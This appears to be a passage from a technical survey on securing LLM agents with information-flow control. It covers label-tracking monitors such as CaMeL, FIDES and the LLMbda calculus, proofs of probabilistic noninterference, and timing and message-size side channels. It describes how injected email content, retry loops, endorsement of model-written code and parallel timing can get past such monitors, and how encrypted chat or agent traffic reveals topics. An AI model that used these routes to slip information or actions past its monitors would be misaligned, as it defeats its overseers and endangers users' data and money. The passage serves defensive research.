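Garby and colleagues wrote their benchmark agent entirely in LLMbda, including its retry loop, so the monitor tracks what passes from one attempt to the next. This closes the channel in CaMeL, but if the first attempt reads the supplier's email and fails, the error message is untrusted, and so is any plan the model writes in response. The policy would then refuse the payment even if the new plan were correct.

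Their solution is to do all the retrying before the agent has access to any real data:

1. The model writes a plan from the user's request and the tool descriptions.
2. The agent runs the plan on artificial data. Tools such as `send_money` do nothing, and the tool that reads files always returns the same placeholder text.
3. If the plan fails, the agent adds the error message to the model's instructions and asks for another plan.
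4. When a plan succeeds, or the agent reaches its limit on retries, the model writes a final version for the real data.

An error in rehearsal can't reveal the user's balance or contain the supplier's words, because neither is in the artificial data. The agent can therefore show the model complete error messages and retry without leaking anything or making a payment. The real data affects only the final run, so the total leak is again that of a single run.

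The final run can still fail, although Garby and colleagues write that their agent won't get stuck during a live run. Their account of its limitations gives reasons to doubt that claim. The rehearsal doesn't raise information-flow errors, so the agent may first encounter a policy block when working with the real account. The language also can't catch many kinds of runtime error. And the model rewrites the plan after the rehearsal, partly because text it copied from the artificial data won't match the real records. The agent checks that the new plan is valid code but doesn't rehearse it.

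Garby and colleagues suggest simulating label checks during the rehearsal, so that the model can correct a plan that would break a policy. They warn against letting a program catch real information-flow errors in the usual way. A program that caught such an error and continued could test one secret bit after another in a single run, which would recreate CaMeL's retry loop inside the interpreter.

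Rehearsal also doesn't control what happens after the final run fails. If the user sees an error and tells the agent to try again, the user is doing by hand what a retry loop does automatically. A person is less likely than a script to repeat a failing task twenty times, but a single retry is enough to pay an invoice twice.

### Who may influence a stop

TINI ignores all leaks that come from whether a program stops or hangs, whoever causes them, while progress-sensitive noninterference forbids them all. Cecchetti argues that neither suits a program that handles both secrets and untrusted code. In the paper's main example, a phone app shows nearby attractions and may tell its server only which region the user is in. The app might hang because of a poor signal, which reveals a little about where the user is, and the user might accept that leak. The user might not accept a leak from malicious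 code supplied with the app that hangs on purpose whenever the user is at a particular place.

Cecchetti's property, nonmalleable progress leakage, separates these cases by restricting who can influence a leak. One half of the definition compares four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacker inputs. If an observer can't tell the secrets apart under the first input, progress under the second input must not let them do so. An attacker therefore can't use untrusted input to create a leak. The other half swaps the roles of secrets and attacker inputs, so that secrets can't change how much control an attacker has over the progress of trusted actions.

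To enforce the property, Cecchetti adds a command that runs a piece of code and then explicitly relabels the fact that it finished. Finishing can become public information in this way, or a trusted fact on which later actions may depend. The type system allows the relabelling only if everyone who can influence whether the code finishes may also read the information that this reveals. Applied to the invoice agent, the rule works as follows:

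| The agent stops if | Who can influence the stop | Who may know the information it depends on | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| the balance is below the user's limit of $500 | the user | the user | allowed |
| the supplier's email contains no date | the supplier | the user and the supplier | allowed |
| the balance is below the amount in the supplier's email | the supplier | the user | forbidden |

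Birgisson and Sabelfeld's type system also rejects the forbidden case, in which the supplier could find the balance with 20 emails. Their definition covers programs with a single output at the end, while Cecchetti's also covers programs that act as they run, and it covers integrity as well as secrecy. An inference procedure can place the new commands for programmers. It adds as few as possible and succeeds whenever a valid placement exists, so a reviewer can see every point where a program may leak by stopping.

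The second row of the table shows that the supplier can still prevent the rent payment by sending an email without a date. The type system allows this, but the payment can count as trusted only if the program marks the step that could fail. Cecchetti's proofs, which a proof assistant has checked, cover a small language with assignments, branches and loops over numbers. To use the method in an agent, a developer would have to extend it to tool calls and language model replies, and decide which of these might fail.

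## Noninterference when the model's output is random

The definitions so far compare one run of a program with another, which assumes that the program always does the same thing on the same input. Agents usually don't, because a language model samples its replies at random. Untrusted data can make an action more or less likely without determining it.

### Why comparing two runs fails

Suppose the supplier's email is too vague to settle whether the invoice is overdue, and the quarantined model answers true 70% of the time with one wording and 30% with another. The invoice program pays whenever the answer is true, so the wording influences the payment. Comparing one run with each wording may not show this, because the agent pays in both runs with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and in neither with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so 42% of such pairs have the same outcome.

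Two runs can also differ when the email has no influence on the output. If the agent asks the model to invent a reference number for a payment, two runs on the same email will probably produce different numbers. A definition of noninterference that requires equal outputs would reject this program whatever the email contains.

A looser definition requires only that the same outputs be possible in both cases. This accepts the invented reference number, but it also accepts the invoice program, because the agent may or may not pay under either wording. It also accepts a program that publishes the user's real PIN 99% of the time and a random PIN otherwise, since any PIN can appear whatever the real one is. Volpano and Smith, in *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, describe this weakness in multithreaded programs. Their earlier type system guaranteed the looser property, but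 programs that passed its checks could still leak secrets through the probabilities of their outputs when the scheduler chose threads at random.

Probabilistic noninterference (PNI) compares the probabilities themselves. Garby and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by James Gray for the standard definition. Let μ_u(q) be the probability that the trusted outputs of P(t, u) are q. PNI requires that, for every t, u, u′ and q,

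μ_u(q) = μ_u′(q).

Here q covers only the outputs that untrusted data must not affect. If the agent makes a payment and also saves an untrusted summary of the email, the probability of "one payment" is the total probability of all runs that make one payment, whatever summary they save. For secrecy, q covers only the public outputs, and the requirement compares the probability of q under two values of the secret.

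A program violates PNI even if changing the email only moves the probability of a payment from 0.7000 to 0.7001. Almost any change to a prompt shifts a model's probabilities slightly, so training a model to disregard the email is not enough. The dependable way to satisfy PNI is to keep trusted outputs from depending on any reply to a prompt that contains the email. A monitor does this by giving each reply the join of all the labels in the prompt.

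### Runs that never finish

If a program sometimes hangs, the probabilities of its outputs add up to less than 1, which is called a subdistribution. Garby and colleagues treat the missing probability as the chance that the program doesn't finish. In their language, this includes failed assertions and other errors that stop a run.

If two programs produce each output with the same probability, they also have the same probability of never finishing, which is 1 minus the sum of the output probabilities. PNI therefore forbids untrusted data from affecting how often a program finishes, but TINI allows this. A version of TINI for programs with random output has to relax PNI's requirement about finishing and keep the rest.

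The obvious repair is to discard the runs that don't finish and compare the probabilities among the others. Garby and colleagues tried this and found that it gives the wrong definition. A short program shows the problem:

```python
bit = random_bit()       # trusted: 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5
if bit == 1:
    parse_date(email)    # ends the run if the email has no date
output(bit)              # trusted
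```

Email A contains a date and email B doesn't. With A, the program outputs 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each. With B, it outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. Among the runs that finish, the probability of 0 is 0.5 with A but 1 with B, so the conditional definition rejects the program.

But the email can only stop a run. If we fix the random bit in advance, the program satisfies TINI for either value. The conditional probabilities differ only because the email stops runs that would have output 1, which makes 0 more common among the runs that finish. If a definition rejects this program, we also could not prove that an agent language with run-time checks satisfies it, because a check that fails only on some random paths skews the probabilities in the same way.

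### Compatible distributions

Garby and colleagues took their definition from a general method in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*. The method orders results by how far a computation has got, so an unfinished computation comes below every result it might still produce. It weakens a noninterference property by requiring two results to be compatible rather than equal. Two results are compatible if some result lies at or above both. For an ordinary deterministic program, two different outputs are incompatible, but "not finished" is compatible with any output, so the weakened property is TINI.

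For random programs, one subdistribution lies below another if it gives every output the same probability or a lower one. Raising a probability means that more runs finish with that output. Two subdistributions μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is an ω of total mass at most 1 such that

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every output q.

Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI) requires μ_u ⌣ μ_u′ for every t, u and u′, which means that letting some of the unfinished runs finish could make the two sets of probabilities equal.

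For each output q, a suitable ω must have ω(q) at least as large as both μ(q) and ν(q). So μ and ν are compatible exactly when the larger of the two values, summed over all outputs, is at most 1.

| Outcomes with one email | Outcomes with another email | Sum of the larger probabilities | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: 0.5; 1: 0.5 | 0: 0.5; unfinished: 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | yes |
| payment: 0.7; no payment: 0.3 | payment: 0.3; no payment: 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | no |
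| no payment: 0.3; unfinished: 0.7 | no payment: 0.7; unfinished: 0.3 | 0.7 | yes |

The top row shows the program with the random bit, which TIPNI accepts. The middle row shows the invoice program with the two vague emails. Every run finishes, so missing probability can't explain the difference, and TIPNI rejects the program.

The bottom row shows the invoice program with a policy that stops the run when it reaches an untrusted payment. The model outputs true as often as before, but those runs now end without a result. The agent never pays, so the wording of the email affects only how often the run stops.

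TIPNI becomes PNI when every run finishes, because both subdistributions then add up to 1 and any ω above both must equal both. It becomes TINI when the model is deterministic. TIPNI is also never stricter than the conditional definition, because if two programs have the same probabilities among the runs that finish, those conditional probabilities form an ω above both subdistributions.

Garby and colleagues also prove a bound on how far two compatible subdistributions can differ. Let div(μ) be the probability of not finishing, and let the statistical distance be

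Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ_q |μ(q) − ν(q)|.

If μ ⌣ ν, then Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

The bound holds because, for any two numbers a and b, |a − b| is twice the larger minus their sum. Summed over all outputs, this is at most 2 minus the total masses of μ and ν, which equals div(μ) + div(ν). For the program with the random bit, the distance is ½ × (0 + 0.5) = 0.25. The probabilities of not finishing are 0 and 0.5, so the bound is also 0.25, and the program leaks as much as the bound permits.

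This distance counts only runs that finish. An observer who can also tell when a run has hung has more information, and for that observer the distance between the two cases is at most the larger of div(μ) and div(ν), which is 0.5 in the example. So if an agent fails to finish in at most 1% of runs whatever the email contains, the email can change the probability of a trusted payment by at most one percentage point. For an agent that gets stuck in a third of its runs, the bound is about 33 percentage points, which gives little assurance.

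After deriving this definition, Garby and colleagues discovered that other researchers had already reached it. Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar used essentially the same property in 2011 for programs that flip coins, and had already proved counterparts of the two special cases and the bound. *Termination-Insensitive Computational Indistinguishability (and Applications to Computational Soundness)* (Unruh, 2011) used an equivalent condition for programs with true-or-false outputs to state cryptographic guarantees for programs that may not finish. Three groups arrived at the same condition from type systems, cryptography and the theory of partial computations, which is some reason to think it is the natural one.

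### Outputs that identify the secret

TIPNI permits some programs that look insecure. Suppose a program outputs a secret bit with probability 0.5 and otherwise hangs, so any output reveals the secret. The larger of each output's probabilities under the two values of the secret is 0.5 for 0 and 0.5 for 1. These add up to 1, so the two cases are compatible.

*Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* defends accepting a non-probabilistic version of this program. An equivalent program picks 0 or 1 at random, loops forever if the pick doesn't match the secret, and otherwise outputs the pick. The output step uses only the random pick, and the loop affects only whether the program finishes, so a termination-insensitive analysis has to accept this second program. Because the two programs behave identically, a definition based on behaviour has to accept both.

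The same trick works for longer secrets. A program can guess a 20-bit secret at random, publish the guess if it is right, and hang if it is wrong. It succeeds in about one run in a million, which is no better than a blind guess, but the observer also learns that the guess was correct. As with deterministic programs, an untracked retry loop makes this leak much worse.

Compatibility is also not transitive. A program that always outputs 0 is compatible with one that never finishes, which is compatible with one that always outputs 1, but the first and third are incompatible. So checking compatibility at each step in a chain of small changes from one input to another doesn't prove compatibility between the two ends.

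### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues prove TIPNI for LLMbda, which is a small functional language based on the lambda calculus, a standard mathematical model of programming with functions. Its programs have one piece of changing state, the conversation with the language model. Four operations act on it:

- `send` adds a value to the conversation as a message. The conversation's label rises to cover every label inside the value, however deeply nested.
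- `recv` samples a reply from the model, adds it to the conversation, reads it as an LLMbda expression and evaluates it.
- `fork` evaluates an expression in a copy of the conversation and then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation and resets its label to the current pc. This is safe because later replies can depend only on messages still in the conversation.

These operations let a programmer write the dual-LLM design as an ordinary function instead of building it into the architecture. Garby and colleagues' `quarantine` function forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends a prompt and returns the reply.

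In the invoice task, the agent calls `quarantine` with a question and the supplier's email. Sending these makes the forked copy of the conversation untrusted, and the true-or-false reply gets the same label. When the fork ends, the agent returns to the user's conversation, which is still trusted. If it then branches on the reply, the pc becomes untrusted and raises the payee's label too, so the assertion inside `send_money` fails.

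Code in a reply inherits the conversation's label, so if an attacker fully controls the reply, the results of its code are untrusted. Garby and colleagues assume nothing about how the interpreter turns the text of a reply into an expression, so the theorem doesn't depend on filtering dangerous code out of replies.

A program can also check whether a value's label may flow to some label l, and choose what to do without risking being stopped. The result could leak information, because LLMbda lets programs compute labels from data. Garby and colleagues therefore label the result with pc ⊔ l. Anyone permitted to see data at l can already tell whether the value is visible at l, so the result gives them nothing new. An earlier rule by Austin and Flanagan labelled the result with the pc alone, which is sound only if there are just two labels.

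Garby and colleagues define a distribution over a program's results by associating each possible run with the list of replies it sampled. A run's weight is the product of the probabilities of those replies, and the probability of a final state is the sum of the weights of all the runs that reach it. In one of their examples, a program asks the model twice, each time in a fork, to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, and counts the heads. Two runs give one head, so the probability of one head is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The probabilities of no heads and two heads are 0.49 and 0.09.

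A final state consists of a value and a conversation. Without the forks, the conversation would record the order of the flips, so heads-tails and tails-heads would be different final states. An observer permitted to see the conversation could tell them apart.

The main theorem covers every LLMbda program without endorsement and observers at every level. If two starting states look the same to an observer at level m, the distributions over what that observer can see are compatible. The theorem also applies to programs that write and run new code during execution, so a developer doesn't need a separate proof for each agent design.

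### Proving TIPNI by skipping restricted computation

To show that two subdistributions are compatible, it is enough to construct an ω above both. Garby and colleagues do this with an alternative set of evaluation rules for the language. For an observer at level m, these rules skip a computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see, and substitute an empty dummy value. The full proof uses 76 rules, because many ordinary rules need one version for visible labels and one or more for restricted ones.

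Under the skipping rules, the program with the random bit never runs `parse_date(email)`, because that call works on untrusted data. The program then outputs 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each, whichever email it has. This distribution is the ω needed for A and B.

Three facts complete the argument. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the subdistributions for two starting states that look the same at m, and let ω₀ and ω₁ be the corresponding subdistributions under the skipping rules.

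1. Skipping never makes a visible outcome less likely. The skipped code could have affected visible results only by stopping the run, and skipped code can't do that. So μ₀ ≤ ω₀ and μ₁ ≤ ω₁.
2. The skipping rules never use restricted data, which is all that differs between the two starting states. So ω₀ = ω₁.
3. The probabilities under the skipping rules add up to at most 1.

Together these give μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁, so ω₀ lies above both.

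Smith and Alpízar's proof used the same idea for a language with assignments and `while` loops. They deleted, or "stripped", the parts of the program's text that compute on restricted data. *Secure Information Flow via Stripping and Fast Simulation* (Alpízar, 2011) extends the technique to a series of languages, including a probabilistic one and one with cryptographic operations. The usual alternative, bisimulation, has to match two runs as they proceed, and Alpízar reports that stripping works in several cases where bisimulation fails. In LLMbda, nobody can delete the restricted parts before the program runs, because some of the code and many of the labels don't exist until the model replies. Garby and colleagues therefore moved the deletion into the evaluation rules.

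The proof establishes more than the definition of TIPNI requires. TIPNI compares inputs two at a time, which leaves a gap that TINI doesn't have. For example, a program that publishes its secret with probability 0.5 and otherwise hangs satisfies TIPNI. For any two secrets, the larger probabilities are both 0.5, which add up to 1, so every pair is compatible. Yet if the secret is a 16-digit card number, the program reveals the whole number half the time.

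No LLMbda program without endorsement can do this. The skipping rules give the same ω for all secrets, not a different one for each pair. For a program to do this, that ω would have to give probability 0.5 to every possible card number, but its probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

Suppose a secret has K equally likely values, and an observer sees either the final public output or that the program has hung. If one ω lies above the subdistributions for all K values, the observer can guess the secret with probability at most 2/K, the same bound as for a deterministic program with one output. Applying TIPNI to each pair of values separately allows a probability just over one half, however large K is. Anyone adapting the definition for another agent system would do better to require a common ω for all inputs that look the same.

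### Endorsement without leaking secrets

To pay the invoice, the program must endorse `overdue`. The email then affects a trusted payment, so TIPNI no longer holds for trusted outputs. Garby and colleagues show that the guarantee for secrets still holds, and call the result insulated TIPNI.

Each label is assumed to have an integrity part and a confidentiality part that vary independently. When a program endorses a value, the result takes its integrity from the label the program specifies and its confidentiality from the value, so endorsing a secret password leaves it secret. The interpreter then joins the pc to both parts.

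Insulated TIPNI is TIPNI for observers who disregard integrity and see all public data, trusted or not. For the invoice agent, it compares two runs with the same email and different bank balances. The distributions over public outputs must be compatible whichever email the attacker sends and whatever the program endorses, so an attacker can't use an endorsement to get the balance into a public message. Insulated TIPNI still allows leaks through whether a run finishes, including those in which an attacker's email sets the threshold.

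The theorem doesn't specify how to divide the labels. If the part that endorsement can change contains only one value, endorsement does nothing and insulated TIPNI is the same as plain TIPNI. If that part is the entire label, endorsement can change anything and the theorem guarantees nothing. Swapping the two parts gives a version for releasing secrets, in which the integrity guarantee still holds.

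This theorem does not guarantee integrity for a program with endorsements. A plan that takes an account number from the email, endorses it and pays that account satisfies insulated TIPNI, even if the account belongs to a thief. Whether an endorsement is reasonable depends on the task and on which values it lets through.

Model-generated code can contain endorsements too. If untrusted text influenced the code, it runs under an untrusted pc, so its endorsements have no effect. But if the program endorsed the text before asking the model for code, the code runs under a trusted pc, and an attacker who influenced the code can make it endorse anything else it reads.

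Garby and colleagues suggest a restricted version that prevents such chains. It marks every value it endorses and stops the program if asked to endorse a marked value. Generated code can't use the unrestricted version because the interpreter rejects it. The change affects only the set of labels, how replies are read and a library function, so the theorems still apply. But Garby and colleagues haven't proved what the restriction achieves for integrity. They show that final outputs alone aren't enough to capture it, because two programs can produce the same value with the same label even when untrusted data decides whether an endorsement happens in only one of them.

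### A verified interpreter

A proof about evaluation rules on paper may not apply to the software that runs the agent. CaMeL's rules exist only as Python code, and Garby and colleagues found the errors in those rules by studying that code. They wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, and proved the theorems about that same interpreter. They believe it is the first program for running language model agents to have machine-checked security theorems.

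An interpreter that calls a language model can give different results each time it runs, but a function in Lean must give the same result for the same arguments. Garby and colleagues resolve this by passing the interpreter an oracle, which contains one reply for each combination of request number and possible conversation. Once the oracle is fixed, the interpreter is an ordinary function. With one oracle, for example, the coin program gets "1" for its first request and "0" for its second, and returns one head.

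The randomness comes from choosing the book. If each entry is an independent sample from the model's distribution for that conversation, then running the interpreter with a random book gives every final state the same probability as the evaluation rules do. Garby and colleagues prove this in Lean. In live use, the interpreter fills in an entry only when it reaches a `recv`, by calling the model over the network. This is equivalent to starting with a whole random book because the interpreter uses each entry at most once.

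The correspondence leaves out the interpreter's step budget, but adding the budget doesn't break TIPNI. The budget only turns some finished runs into unfinished ones, which lowers probabilities, so the same ω is still an upper bound on them.

### Assumptions about the model and its tools

The theorems assume that each reply depends only on the current conversation and fresh randomness. They don't assume that the model resists prompt injection or that anyone knows its probabilities. A model service with memory shared between requests would break the assumption about replies. The email in a quarantined conversation could then influence a later reply in the user's conversation, even though no message there contains the email, and the interpreter would label that reply trusted. Lean can't check how a provider runs its service, so the proof doesn't cover the network call.

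Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of tools is also limited. All data sources are part of the program, and tools are LLMbda functions that take a record of the world and return an updated one. In their banking experiments, `send_money` adds an entry to this record's list of transactions, and a Python layer copies the result back to the simulated bank when the program ends. The theorem applies to real tools only as far as these functions describe them correctly. The developer also has to label each data source correctly and put an assertion before every sensitive action.

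TIPNI covers only the final state, but a real payment takes effect immediately. If a program pays an invoice and then gets stuck, the run has no outcome under the theorem, although the money has gone. Askarov and colleagues' counting program never finishes, whatever the secret, so it satisfies TIPNI. But if it published its numbers through a live tool, an outsider could read the secret from the last number. To cover agents with live tools, the definition would have to compare distributions over sequences of actions, including those of runs that stop partway.

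The final state also doesn't record how long a run took, how large its requests were or how many it made. If one email makes the quarantined model write three words and another makes it write three pages, and the program discards the text, both runs can end in the same state. The runs are then identical under the theorem, but a network observer could distinguish them.

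## Timing, ordering and message size

Costa and colleagues state that the formal model behind FIDES excludes side channels such as timing and the length of network packets. The model's observer sees only the public variables in the datastore, so two runs that leave the same public values count as identical even if one takes a second and the other takes an hour. A theorem proved in such a model covers only the observations that the model represents. Labels don't cover timing either, because they attach to values, and a delay is not a value in the program.

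Costa and colleagues also assume that adversaries don't directly observe the agent's exchanges with the language model. In practice, an agent often reaches the model over a network, where observers can't read the encrypted messages but can see their length and timing.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program on private data so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. He sorted leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places the program can write and others can read, such as temporary files. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and a second program on the same machine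 can detect the pattern from changes in how fast it runs itself.

The invoice agent has counterparts to all three. It may save a note in a shared folder, the model provider's bill rises with the length of the supplier's email, and a long email delays the payment. The bill also matters for integrity, because Costa and colleagues mention attackers who make an agent take extra turns or call expensive tools just to raise its costs.

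Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system. An agent's designer therefore has to decide which effects to model, and timing is hard to leave out if the agent does several things at once.

### When a delay changes the agent's own result

Internal timing is a channel in which a delay changes what the program itself computes. Suppose the invoice agent runs two tasks in parallel, and both set the invoice's status:

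```python
def summarise_attachments():
    for item in email.attachments:     # untrusted; one second each
        save_summary(item)             # accepts untrusted data
    invoice.status = "pay"             # constant: trusted

def check_for_dispute():
    wait(30)                           # seconds
    invoice.status = "hold"            # constant: trusted

run_in_parallel(summarise_attachments, check_for_dispute)
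if invoice.status == "pay":
    send_money(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
```

The last write stands, so the result depends on the number of attachments:

| Attachments | Agent writes "pay" after | Agent writes "hold" after | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | "hold" |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 30 seconds | "pay" |

The program-counter label is untrusted inside the loop but returns to trusted when the loop ends. Both possible values of `invoice.status` are constants from the trusted program, so the status and the payment are trusted too. A supplier who attaches more than 30 files gets paid, although no untrusted value reached the status and no untrusted condition decided which line ran.

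Each task satisfies noninterference by itself, because `summarise_attachments` always ends with "pay" and `check_for_dispute` always ends with "hold". They violate it only when they share a variable. In a real system the durations would vary, so extra attachments would make the payment more likely without guaranteeing it. A definition of noninterference would then have to compare probabilities, as PNI does.

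Volpano and Smith studied the same problem for secrets in multithreaded programs. They run every branch on a secret as a single uninterrupted step, so that its duration can't affect other threads. They also require loop conditions to be public, which Cecchetti says makes programming nearly untenable. The same restriction applied to integrity would forbid the loop over the supplier's attachments.

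A language's definition usually leaves open how the scheduler chooses the next thread, so a program that is secure under one scheduler may leak under another. *Probabilistic Noninterference for Multi-threaded Programs* (Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands, 2000) defines a security property that holds for a wide class of schedulers and that programs keep when they run in parallel. The property compares threads step by step. An agent developer would need to apply it carefully, because a call to a language model looks like one step in the program but may take two seconds or two minutes, depending on the email.

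A simpler repair for the invoice agent is to have each task write to its own variable, wait for both tasks, and then apply a fixed rule, such as letting "hold" override "pay". Provided both tasks finish, the attachments then affect the timing of the decision but not its outcome.

The order in which results arrive can leak information into a conversation. Suppose an agent asks a quarantined model about five emails in parallel and adds each answer's variable name to the conversation as it arrives. Five names can arrive in 5! = 120 orders, so the order can carry up to log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits into a conversation that is still labelled trusted. Adding the names in the order of the requests closes this channel. Costa and colleagues' published planning loop makes one tool call at a time, so it avoids the problem.

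Timing can affect a program that reads a clock even if no tasks run in parallel. If an agent skips a check after running for more than five minutes, a long email can make it skip the check. The clock reading therefore needs the labels of everything that could have delayed the program. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe a stricter proposal, from a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner, in which each program sees only a virtual time that depends on its own activities. The slides note that this proposal is limited because people have a sense of time outside the system.

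### What encrypted chat responses reveal

An external timing channel leaks information to someone outside the system who measures a delay. A supplier who can tell to the nearest second when a payment arrives within a one-minute window can distinguish 60 cases, or about 5.9 bits, and could distinguish more with a finer clock. Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time of an action can in principle encode an unbounded amount of information.

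Message sizes leak information in a similar way. Chat services usually send a reply in pieces as the model generates it, often one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The usual encryption hides the text but adds only a constant to its length, so the sizes of the encrypted pieces reveal the lengths of the tokens. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct replies. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that the attack reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

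In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to detect a topic, which can work even when a service sends several tokens at once. They sent 28 commercial chat models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each wording 100 times, and up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted pieces and the time between them, then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions, holding back 20 of the 100 wordings for testing.

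The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. The best classifier for Amazon's Nova Lite scored 71.2%, the lowest of the 28. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone.

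McDonald and Bar Or also project that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, the classifier would reach 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall for 17 models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a classifier that raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate and 20% recall, there would be about 13 false alarms for every correct one. McDonald and Bar Or recommend reading the projection conservatively.

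The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had deployed fixes by the end of August, Mistral followed in September, and Microsoft protected the models on its Azure service in October. Other providers declined or didn't respond.

### What an agent's traffic reveals

An agent's traffic has more structure than a chat model's, because the agent pauses while tools run and may send a burst of data when a tool returns a file. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and GPTs (customised agents on OpenAI's ChatGPT). When an agent generated an image, for example, the traffic consisted of a short text, a pause and then a large burst. Their classifier distinguished five kinds of activity with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents a user was talking to, with an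 F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.866. They report that providers often already batch tokens and pad messages, which hides the lengths of single tokens but not the pauses and bursts.

Knowing which agents someone uses can reveal more about the person. Zhang, Deng and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 categories and guessed the categories of 49 people from their preferences among agents. The right category was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

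*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of two to five agents working on tasks such as coding, bargaining and contract analysis. The observer sees the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages between agents. A classifier that used every traffic feature picked the right one of ten task categories about 85% of the time. Without any features based on size, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The remaining information comes from patterns that the workflow creates in the traffic, such as alternating bursts and pauses. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

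These figures probably overstate how well an attacker would do in practice. All the agents used one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a local server, and Pouryousef and colleagues captured the traffic inside the machine, where network delays could not affect it. The attacker also had labelled examples from every category. When the researchers trained the classifier on one way of organising the team of agents and tested it on another, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

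Running the model locally doesn't prevent leaks if the agent contacts other machines. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 websites to answer a question. An internet provider can see the domain names and the times of the visits. Jeong and colleagues' attack used only this information and recovered over 73% of the purpose and subject matter of users' prompts, on a scale they devised. The attack assumes that the user has no VPN and that the domain names are visible.

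The list of websites an agent visits is only partly a side channel. It is also an implicit flow, because the prompt determines which sites the agent visits. A designer could treat each domain name as a message that the internet provider can read and apply the usual confidentiality policy, but this would block research on any private question unless the user agreed to reveal the domains. A designer can't handle timing and size as directly, because every message the agent sends has both.

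### Padding, batching and fixed schedules

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences for chat models, all on versions of GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random-length text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | larger messages |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | text appears in jumps |
| Insert fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | typically two to three times the traffic |

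A drop of four or five points can still matter when the topic is rare. In the projections, the OpenAI-hosted GPT-4o mini had a score of 98.6% and a precision of 100% at 10% recall. For the Microsoft-hosted version, the figures were 93.4% and 2.3%. The projections are rough, but they help explain why McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks.

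Random padding is weaker against an observer who collects more data. Adding a random number of bytes to one token hides the token's length well, but over hundreds of tokens the random amounts average out, and the observer can estimate the total length of the reply. Padding also leaves the timing unchanged.

Fixed sizes and schedules give much stronger protection. The agent pads every message to the same size and sends one at each scheduled time, using a dummy message when it has nothing to send. If the schedule has room for the longest possible run, the sizes and times don't depend on the secret. The destinations must also be the same in every run. An invoice agent that contacts the bank only when it pays reveals the payment by connecting, so it would need to send the bank a harmless request of the same size in runs where it doesn't pay.

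The delay added by a fixed schedule depends on the slowest reply. If a model's replies take between 2 and 60 seconds and average 5, a task with ten replies normally takes 50 seconds, but a fixed schedule stretches it to ten minutes. A shorter schedule has to cut off slow runs, and a cut-off reveals that the run was slow. McDonald and Bar Or mention NetShaper, which lets an operator trade privacy against overhead. It regulates the size and timing of traffic at periodic intervals and provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the traffic's statistics can depend on the data.

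### Predictive mitigation

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator that works without planning for the slowest case in advance. It predicts when each output will be ready and holds early outputs until the predicted time, so their timing reveals nothing. If an output is late, the prediction fails and the mitigator switches to a slower schedule. An observer therefore gets information only from failed predictions.

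A simple version releases one output every q seconds and doubles the interval after each failure. The intervals grow so quickly that k failures take at least

q + 2q + 4q + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹q = (2ᵏ − 1)q seconds.

Let M = T/q be the number of original intervals in a run of T seconds. There can then be at most log₂(M + 1) failures. Each failure either happens at one of M times or doesn't happen, so there are at most (M + 1)ᵏ timing patterns, where k is the largest possible number of failures. The leak is therefore at most

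(log₂(M + 1))² bits.

With q = 10 seconds, this comes to about 171 bits in a day and 466 bits in a year. If the program could choose freely whether to send something in each ten-second interval, it could leak 8,640 bits in a day and over three million in a year. Askarov, Zhang and Myers describe a general class of mitigators that can meet any chosen bound but reduce performance.

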